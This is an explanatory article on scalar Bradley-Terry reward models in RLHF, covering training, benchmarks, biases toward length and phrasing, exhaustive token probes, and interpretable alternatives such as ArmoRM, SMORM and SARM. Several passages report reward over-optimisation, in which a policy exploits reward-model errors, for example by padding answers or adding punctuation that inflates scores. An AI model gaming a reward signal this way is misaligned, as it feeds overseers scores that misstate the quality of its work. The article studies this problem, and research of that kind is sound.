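# Scalar Bradley-Terry reward models: why they are hard to interpret, what language-model ability they leave unused, and the alternatives that write before scoring

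## How does a language model become a scalar reward model?

A reward model scores or ranks responses to a prompt as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being optimised in the last step is called the policy. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer post-training process, which also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

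Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The usual reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Many papers call it a discriminative reward model, and others call it a scalar reward model. Critics complain that the number comes with no explanation and that the model no longer uses its ability to write and reason.

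### Preference data

The training data are comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt and two or more responses and marks the best one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a trio of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern. Its labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. Shuffling all these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass. Keeping every pair from a prompt in the same batch fixed this. The labels are also noisy, since the training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

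The labeller can also be a language model. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses per prompt from a small Llama model and had a much larger Llama model choose the better response.

### Swapping the head

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers (several thousand in current models) that carries information about the text up to that point. The final layer, the language-modelling head, turns a hidden state into a probability for each token that might come next. To write, the model uses those probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

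To build a scalar reward model, an engineer replaces the language model's final layer, the language-modelling head, with a reward head and keeps the rest of the network. The reward head is usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds the products to give one number.

The starting model varies in size and in whether it has been instruction-tuned. The InstructGPT team removed the final layer of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model; a 175-billion-parameter version was unstable in training. Ankner and colleagues started their baseline reward models from pretrained Llama 3 models without instruction tuning. More recently, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) started from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

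Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts and documented the steps that papers tend to skip. They initialised the reward head with random weights, so its scores are meaningless before training. Training then adjusts the head and, in the standard recipe, the whole network beneath it.

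They read the score only at the special token that marks the end of the response. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the first position whose hidden state can draw on the complete response. The head also produces a number at every other position. For one summary in their paper, the numbers begin at −4.87, stay negative through nearly all of the text, reach 0.24 at the closing question mark and end at 0.65, which is the reward. The training loss doesn't use the earlier numbers, so they shouldn't be read as judgments of the summary so far.

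### The Bradley-Terry formula

The labels say which response won, and the head has to output a score. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It gives each item a hidden strength and makes the probability of winning proportional to that strength. If the strength of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the score, then the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected one $y_r$ is

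$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted preference is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the labeller had picked the other response, the loss would have been 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Training therefore corrects the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly. The formula also allows for noisy labels, because two responses with equal scores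 get a predicted preference of exactly one half.

Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. Only differences matter, as Lambert notes in the book's chapter on reward models. The preference data therefore don't determine a zero point, so the InstructGPT team chose one. Before starting reinforcement learning, they shifted the trained reward model's output so that the labellers' own demonstration answers had an average score of zero.

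Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley-Terry model was made for contests in which the same players meet repeatedly. Public chatbot rankings work this way, and in one that they cite, 130 models averaged more than 26,000 matches each. In reward-model data, however, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate strength for it. The network therefore has to predict the strength from the text, including for responses that no labeller has seen.

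### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of the reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no further training, and only the order of the scores matters.

In reinforcement learning the score becomes the signal that changes the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

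$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives the response, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's probability for the same response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The InstructGPT team added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

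Two other algorithms are common in this literature. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the log-ratio above in place of the score, so a DPO-trained model can also serve as a reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Researchers use it to train policies, and also reward models that write text.

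### How researchers test reward models

Researchers commonly measure a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs, which is how often it gives the better response the higher score. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Much of the published evidence comes from three benchmarks that test different things.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, covers ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning. Many of its pairs have a checkable reason for preferring one response, such as a bug in the rejected code. The safety pairs test whether a model scores refusals higher when requests are dangerous and answers higher when they are harmless.

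*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) objected that benchmarks often take the good response from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model can score well by recognising the strong model's style. In most of RM-Bench, the same model writes both responses, and the rejected one contains a subtle error. Each response comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" ones compare a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

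*AdaJudge* (2026) describes JudgeBench as a test of objective correctness rather than preference, with questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong scalar model, that give some sense of the benchmarks' relative difficulty: 93.7% on RewardBench, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench.

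### Three choices inside one design

Researchers usually contrast scalar reward models with generative ones, which output their judgement as generated tokens. This contrast combines three choices that a designer can make separately: the training objective, the form of the output, and the computation that comes before the output.

Sun and colleagues change only the training objective. They argue that best-of-N and similar uses require only the right order of responses, so any score that rises whenever the true reward rises will do. They train an ordinary classifier to label each response separately as preferred or not preferred. The classifier still produces one number from one forward pass (a single run of the text through the network).

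Wu and colleagues keep a Bradley-Terry loss but replace the scalar output with token probabilities. In the "fast" mode of their model, F/S-RM, both responses go into one prompt, and the judgement is the probability of "A" against "B" as the first token of the answer. This makes the model pairwise, whereas the standard scalar model is pointwise and scores each response alone. F/S-RM keeps its language-modelling head but writes no explanation in this mode.

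GenRM (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, *Generative Verifiers*, 2024) uses neither a reward head nor the Bradley-Terry loss. Its prompt ends with a question about whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of the token "Yes". One version answers immediately, while another, GenRM-CoT, first generates a step-by-step check. The CLoud model of Ankner and colleagues also generates text before scoring, but it keeps the reward head and the Bradley-Terry loss. It writes a critique, and the reward head then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique.

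| Model | Training objective | Output | Computation before the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scalar reward model | Bradley-Terry | Number from a reward head | One forward pass |
| Classifier-trained scalar model | Classification of single responses | Number | One forward pass |
| F/S-RM, fast mode | Bradley-Terry, plus a term that keeps probability on "A" and "B" | Token probability | One forward pass |
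| GenRM, direct | Next-token prediction | Token probability | One forward pass |
| GenRM-CoT | Next-token prediction | Token probability | Generated reasoning |
| CLoud | Bradley-Terry, plus next-token prediction on critiques | Number from a reward head | Generated critique |

So a "generative" reward model may produce no text to read, and a "Bradley-Terry" model can still produce some. An objection to one column of the table may not apply to the other two.

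### The two complaints

The main complaint about interpretability is that a person who sees the score cannot tell where it came from. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) blames the "black-box nature" of reward models, and argues that people need to understand the scores to check that the model's internal decisions match human preferences. *R1-Reward* (2025), on reward models for images and text, says that scalar rewards "lack transparency". *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls scalar models "opaque, offering no intermediate reasoning steps to justify the model's decisions". This objection concerns the computation column, since a bare "Yes" token also comes without reasoning steps.

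*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the training signal. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which response won, not on which qualities decided the comparison or how much each one counted, so the model can learn to rely on any feature that correlates with winning. Generating text before the score would not by itself add this information to the labels.

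A scalar reward model discards the language-modeling head, so it scores a response without generating text. Zhang and colleagues object that this "does not utilize the text-generation capabilities that LLMs are fundamentally designed for". They say it gives up instruction tuning shared with other tasks, step-by-step reasoning, and the option of spending more computation on a hard case. *RRC* (2026) still describes the advantage of generative reward models in nearly the same words. Ankner and colleagues note that without generated text, any reasoning about a response has to happen implicitly, inside one forward pass, and they hypothesize that this limits how good the reward model can be. Wu and colleagues add that scalar models often lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, which they attribute to the same unused capabilities.

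The two complaints often appear together. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes both in a single sentence, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the lack of transparency may itself limit scalar models on preference tasks that need a lot of reasoning. But one complaint concerns what a human reader can learn from the output, and the other concerns what the model can work out before it scores. A piece of text could help with either one without helping with the other.

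## What does a single reward score tell you, and what does it hide?

Suppose a reward model gives a response a score of 2.3. A critic who calls that score hard to interpret could mean that 2.3 has no meaning by itself, that it doesn't show which qualities of the response led to it, or that nobody can predict how the model will score a slightly different response. These problems have different causes and remedies, though critics often conflate them. For example, choosing a zero point gives the score a reference but doesn't explain why the response received it.

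### The number has no absolute meaning

Adding one constant to all of a model's scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, and the freedom goes further than that. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, each prompt can have its own constant:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the constant $C(x)$ cancels. A response that scores 2.3 on a medical question needn't be better than one that scores −1.0 on a request for a poem. The constants are also a problem when developers combine reward models, because the median of five scores means little if each model has its own $C(x)$. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty to the loss, the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero.

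The gap between two scores is more informative than either score alone, but published models don't all share a scale. In *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the insides of reward models, Nadaf (2026) ran two 8-billion-parameter models on the same helpfulness pairs from RewardBench. The average size of the gap was 6.4 for a Skywork model and 0.08 for ArmoRM, whose score combines ratings on 19 objectives. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert those gaps to preference probabilities of 99.8% and 52%. Yet the two models were about equally accurate on a set of diagnostic pairs, at 93.5% and 94.2%.

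Much of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that, in general, it doesn't matter which of several reward functions is the true one if they all lead to the same outcome in use. Best-of-N keeps the same response whatever the constant is, and GRPO's normalisation within each group removes both the constant and the scale. But the constant does affect a fixed cut-off, such as discarding every response that scores below zero.

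### The score doesn't show which qualities produced it

Take a toy reward model that looks at two qualities, accuracy and tone, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Response A has accuracy 2 and tone 0. Response B has accuracy 0 and tone 1. Here are two sets of weights, with the weight on accuracy first:

| | Weights (1, 0.5) | Weights (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
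| Score of B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Predicted preference for A | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Predicted preference for the response with better tone, when the pair differs only by 1 in tone | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The two models make the same prediction and have the same loss on A and B, although one rewards good tone and the other penalizes it. Any weights fit equally well if twice the accuracy weight minus the tone weight equals 1.5, including (0.75, 0), which ignores tone.

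More labels on A and B would measure the 0.82 more precisely, but all of these weightings would still fit it. Labels on another pair with the same trade-off, such as four points of accuracy against two of tone, wouldn't narrow them down either. Labels on a pair that differs only by one point of tone would. If labellers choose the better tone 62% of the time, the weight on tone is 0.5, and the weight on accuracy is therefore 1.

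The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), states the general version. Fitting a linear reward head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' hidden states, and the comparisons determine the weights only in directions that change those differences. A real model is also much harder to interpret than the toy one, because the hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries, none of them labeled "accuracy" or "tone" or anything similar.

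More varied data solves the problem of accuracy and tone because a developer can find or write responses that match in accuracy and differ in tone. It doesn't help when two qualities always occur together. For example, thorough answers tend to be long. Suppose the more thorough response in every training pair is also longer by the same amount. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, so weights on length and thoroughness of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) give the same prediction for every such pair, however many the developer collects. They give different predictions for a padded answer that is one unit longer than its rival and no more thorough. The predicted probability that the padded answer is preferred is 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 respectively. A policy can learn to write padded answers even though the training data contain none.

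Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. They argue that a reward model can generalise reliably only if every combination of the underlying qualities has some chance of appearing in the data. If two qualities are perfectly correlated, no method can separate their effects, and if they are strongly correlated, separating them takes a lot of data. They recommend that developers intervene when collecting comparisons rather than rely only on whatever pairs turn up.

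Length and quality can be almost perfectly correlated in real comparisons. In the human comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), whose outputs differ in quality by design, the longer output was the better one 99.3% of the time. The researchers then regenerated outputs to fixed word counts, to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and had annotators judge the pairs again. Even this couldn't isolate a bias towards length, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count may change quality in other ways.

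In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and joined three copies of the same answer, which tripled its length without adding information. The repeated answers lost to ordinary ones more often than they won, while answers with more detail won more often. Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers contain more information. That is probably right for this judge, but repetition is itself a defect, so the test didn't isolate the effect of length.

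The toy example showed a disagreement about tone, and working reward models show a similar one about length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model chose the ordinary correct answer over the wrong one no more often than chance, but it chose the wordy correct answer over the wrong one at a high rate. Several newer models were less likely to choose a correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses and seem to have overcorrected.

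Correcting for length also causes errors, because people sometimes do want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two correction methods. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

A single score also hides whose preferences it reflects. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon, while untrained users ask other questions and may not like such answers. If the data don't record who is asking, a model can learn that jargon is good in general. Even when everyone sees the same prompts, a model fitted to all the labels together learns an average that may suit neither group. Having the model write a reason would not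 necessarily recover what mattered to the labeller. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that a model can reach the correct label with an unsound critique.

### Its behaviour on new inputs is hard to foresee

If several weightings fit the training data equally well, models with the same test accuracy should behave differently on unfamiliar responses. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The models performed almost equally well on test data similar to the training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

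The researchers then had each model pick the best of 16 new responses. Models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue and at every model size. Some of these disagreements could be harmless choices between near-ties, but models from other pretraining runs also gave the winning responses significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them. Disagreement over the ranking of summaries also grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

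Small edits can also change which response a reward model prefers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation, that shouldn't change which response is better. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The study's seven scalar models and three generative ones had similar drops, so this fragility isn't specific to scalar scores. But the generative models gave their verdict as the probability of "A" or "B", so the study doesn't show whether writing a critique first would help.

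Fein and colleagues also found that adding a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Edits like these test only what a researcher has thought to vary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that limit by testing exhaustively. They took ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3 family language models. Nine of the ten were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025.

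The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each response was a single token, and each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for the Gemma models and 128,000 for the Llama ones. These vocabularies include whole words in many languages, word fragments, emoji, pieces of computer code and blank space. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer from best to worst.

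**Disagreement between similar models.** Two of the ten models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first and "felicity" second, with "wonder", "hope" and the rare coinage "sonder" also near the top. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also ranked highly. The lists differed even more at the bottom, where the Gemma model put slurs, profanities and words for violence, and the Llama model put mostly scraps of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness is more visible in one model and training for helpfulness in the other. This is a guess, because developers document their training data poorly.

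The token rankings were positively correlated across all ten models. Models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard tended to rank tokens alike. Sharing a base model had a smaller additional effect, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) later traced to the base models themselves. With only ten models, the relative size of the two effects is uncertain.

The researchers repeated the test with the prompt framed as "best thing ever" and as "worst thing ever". Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. If the model simply placed words on one scale from bad to good, the second ranking would have been the reverse of the first. The overlap is not very surprising, because the score is supposed to measure how good an answer is, and a scrap of code is a bad answer to either question.

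More worryingly, Christian and colleagues found that eight of the ten models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones on the "greatest" prompt. The models' scores rose more steeply with emotional tone, as rated in published word lists, among the positive words. On the "worst" prompt the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal. The researchers compare this to experiments in which people attend more to an option's merits when choosing and more to its faults when rejecting. Because developers normally ask labellers which response is better, the researchers worry that the resulting reward models may distinguish poorly among bad responses, where fine distinctions matter most for training against harmful output. The evidence for the reversal is thin, and they didn't test this concern by training models on "which is worse?"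 labels.

The reward models scored common English words higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are also more common in English, so the researchers controlled for emotional tone. With that control, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Tone may therefore explain most of the apparent frequency bias for "best", but it can't easily explain the result for "worst". The researchers suspect that the reward models retain some of their base models' tendency to favour common words.

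**Identity groups.** The Gemma model described above ranked words for Black people near the very bottom as answers to the "greatest thing" prompt, and the Llama model did the same with words for gay people. To see whether people would agree, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia topics and asks which they rank higher. They collected 1.8 million comparisons from 12,515 users, covering more than 7,000 topics, and had the ten models score the same topics as answers to a reworded prompt.

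The site's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Sexual topics fell too, with "Human sexual activity" dropping from 45th to 5,913th. The models also disagreed with one another. Five put "Unconditional love" first, one put "Sports bra" first, and another put the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between pairs of models and 0.29 between a model and the site's users. Ignoring ties, this means that on average two models put about 78% of topic pairs in the same order, and a model and the users about 65%.

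The website's users are volunteers, so they aren't a fair sample of human opinion. They also see pictures and choose between two topics, whereas the models scored each topic as an answer to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The name of an ethnic group is a strange answer to that question, which may account for part of the drop. Christian and colleagues think the main cause is harmlessness training, in which the names of minority groups are disproportionately common in unsafe or rejected responses. If they are right, the problem is the same as with length and thoroughness. Group names and abuse occur together in the training pairs, so the model can learn to penalise the names. Testing that explanation would require training data that the developers haven't documented.

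### A number is easy to test

The same study responds to the complaint that scalar rewards are opaque by arguing that a model can be easy to probe even when its reasons are hidden. Because the output is one number from one forward pass, a researcher can run hundreds of thousands of tests and sort the results. The idea came from a programmer's argument that one should test a mathematical function on every 32-bit floating-point number, since there are only about four billion of them. A model that writes a 300-token critique needs about 300 passes for each response, and someone then has to read or classify a quarter of a million critiques.

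This advantage comes from having a quick numerical score for each response on its own, which doesn't require a reward head. The direct version of GenRM, which uses the probability of "Yes" as its score, would allow the same test. A pairwise model would need far more computation, because 128,000 tokens form about 8 billion pairs.

Scoring takes little compute, which also partly solves the puzzle of the two weightings. We can't tell from the training pair whether the toy model treats good tone as a merit, but anyone with access to the trained model can score two responses that differ only in tone. The one with better tone will score 0.5 higher under one weighting and 0.5 lower under the other. Fein and colleagues test for length and hedging in this way. Such tests show what a model rewards, but only better preference data can show whether the labellers wanted it to.

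Exhaustive testing is practical only for very short responses, because the Llama vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers and a normal response runs to hundreds of tokens. For longer strings, Christian and colleagues used a search method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The Gemma model that ranked "LOVE" first gave it a score of 4.6, but the search found that two asterisks followed by "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4 on the same prompt. The complete ranking of single tokens had not shown that a little punctuation could double the best score. The researchers didn't test whether any of these quirks carry over to a policy trained on the scores.

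Nadaf makes a related argument that a scalar reward model's internals should be easier to interpret than a text-writing model's. Researchers have one number to explain instead of a distribution over some 50,000 possible tokens, and each preference pair supplies a ready-made contrast. But the first results were discouraging. In both models that Nadaf examined, the amount a component added to the score poorly predicted how much the score changed when Nadaf swapped that component's output for another.

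## Can a scalar reward be explained without generating text?

The reward head's weighted sum is easy to compute, but it explains little when we don't know what the entries of the hidden state mean. Some researchers have tried to make the terms of the sum interpretable while keeping the single forward pass. One way is to train the network to predict ratings of known qualities, such as helpfulness, and compute the score from those predictions. Another is to find recurring patterns in the hidden state and then name them.

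### Building the score from named attributes

ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, is the best-known model with named scores. Its developers froze a finished Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a new linear layer to ratings on fixed scales. The layer has 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Ratings keep information that comparisons lose. A comparison records only the winner, so a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

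To turn the 19 scores into one, a small gating network takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and gives each attribute a weight. The weights $g_i$ are never negative and sum to 1:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose there were only two attributes, helpfulness and safety. A full answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.9. On a harmless prompt, the gate might use weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the answer wins by 0.68 to 0.42. On a dangerous prompt, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the refusal wins by 0.78 to 0.32. A reader can see which attribute determined each result, but not why the gate produced those weights, because the gate is a neural network with three hidden layers.

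Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any such weighting would have favoured long responses. To correct for this, the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation with verbosity to zero on one reference dataset. The correlation may not be zero on other data.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Most of the gain came from the harder chat and reasoning categories. Readable scores evidently didn't reduce accuracy here, but ArmoRM was also trained on the ratings and further preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its structure.

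ArmoRM's developers left the network itself unchanged. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, instead trained one network with two heads, a system they call SMORM. One head gives an ordinary score, and the other predicts five attribute ratings. The loss adds the two objectives:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + \sum_{k} \big(a_k(x',y') - t_k\big)^2$$

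Here $a_k$ is the predicted rating for attribute $k$, and $t_k$ is the rating in the data. The rated responses $(x',y')$ don't have to be the ones in the preference pairs.

To test robustness, the researchers optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy with no drift penalty, on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. They used a separate, fixed 7-billion-parameter preference model as the gold evaluator to check whether a rising reward reflected better responses. SMORM's gold scores rose steadily under PPO and in best-of-N with up to 405 samples. Averaging two separately trained models, one per objective, worked under PPO but did worse than the ordinary reward model alone in best-of-N. When the researchers built the reward models on a stronger 7-billion-parameter network, the baselines no longer showed clear over-optimisation on unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM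 still scored highest.

SMORM's ordinary score was about as robust when used alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. The robustness therefore seems to come from training the shared network on the attribute ratings. A developer could get this benefit while showing users only a single unexplained number.

The attribute scores were still useful for diagnosis. When the policy trained against an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, its responses scored higher only on complexity and verbosity, and lower on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. When it trained against SMORM's ordinary score, all five attribute scores rose. These measurements came from SMORM's own attribute head, so the second result is partly circular.

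The paper's abstract also highlights a 7-billion-parameter model that beats a 70-billion-parameter one. Their RewardBench scores are 89.0 and 88.8. The smaller model is ahead on chat and slightly behind on safety and reasoning. Both learned from the same 20,000 rated responses, but the smaller one also learned from 40,000 preference pairs. The result is better evidence that easily collected comparisons can make up for scarce ratings than that the design can make up for a tenfold difference in size.

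### Do the names fit the scores?

An output labelled "correctness" predicts the correctness rating a rater would give, but it may do so using something other than correctness. The SMORM paper tests this on RM-Bench. The table gives the average correctness score of the right response minus that of the wrong one.

| RM-Bench pairs | Trained on ratings alone | Trained on ratings and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
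| Right response more detailed | −0.32 | 0.43 |
| Same style | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Right response more concise | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When trained on ratings alone, the "correctness" score on average didn't distinguish right responses from wrong ones when their style was equal, and when style differed it favoured the more concise response. It would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of correctness. Adding comparisons to the training mostly fixed the score, but it was called "correctness" in both versions, so users could only find out which one they had by running a test like this.

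Part of the difficulty comes from the ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied people's ratings of AI models on seven attributes and found that they were strongly correlated and shared a common component, "perceived quality". The ratings still carried some information about specific attributes after that component was removed. But a model that learns from such ratings can predict most of the attribute ratings fairly well from a general impression.

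Good ratings are also expensive. HelpSteer2, one of the few large human-rated datasets, has about 20,000 responses, while UltraFeedback has 240,000 rated by GPT models. It isn't obvious which kind of rating a developer should buy, because results in the SMORM experiments were mixed. A 2-billion-parameter model trained only on attribute ratings scored higher on RewardBench with human ratings (55.8 against 50.6), while a 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with GPT ratings (76.3 against 66.0).

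*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) avoids attribute ratings by splitting ordinary preference data into many reward heads, ordered by how much variation each captures. The heads are unnamed, so researchers must work out what each one responds to.

### Rewriting the hidden state as features

Sparse autoencoders take the same route in much finer detail. A single entry of a hidden state is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very long list:

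$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a strength for every feature, and TopK keeps the largest $k$ and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ then uses those $k$ strengths to compute $\hat{h}$, a reconstruction of the hidden state $h$. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ and uses no human labels. Researchers hope that having to rebuild $h$ from only a few features will make each feature correspond to one recognisable idea.

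Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made this part of the reward model itself. To build their model, SARM, they ran a Llama model on 50 million passages of web text, collected hidden states from its middle layer at the ends of sentences, and trained an autoencoder on them. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that means 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at once. They then discarded every layer above the middle, froze the encoder and put a reward head directly on the features:

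$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i} w_i z_i$$

The researchers trained the head and the remaining Llama layers on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They then collected the passages that activated each feature and had GPT-4o describe what those passages had in common.

Each feature contributes its activation strength times its weight to the score. GPT-4o describes feature 58353 roughly as "calculations and programming", and the feature has a weight of +0.000801. Feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.000877. If a response activated the first at a strength of 100 and the second at 50 (invented numbers), the first would add 0.080 to the score and the second would subtract 0.044.

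SARM's largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, an updated version of the benchmark. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 71.8. About two thirds of SARM's lead comes from one of six categories, Ties, and it scored lower than Skywork on safety and factuality. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the pretrained features do help. The study does not test an ordinary reward head on the same half of Llama with the same data, so it can't show how much readability lowers the score. The versions built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

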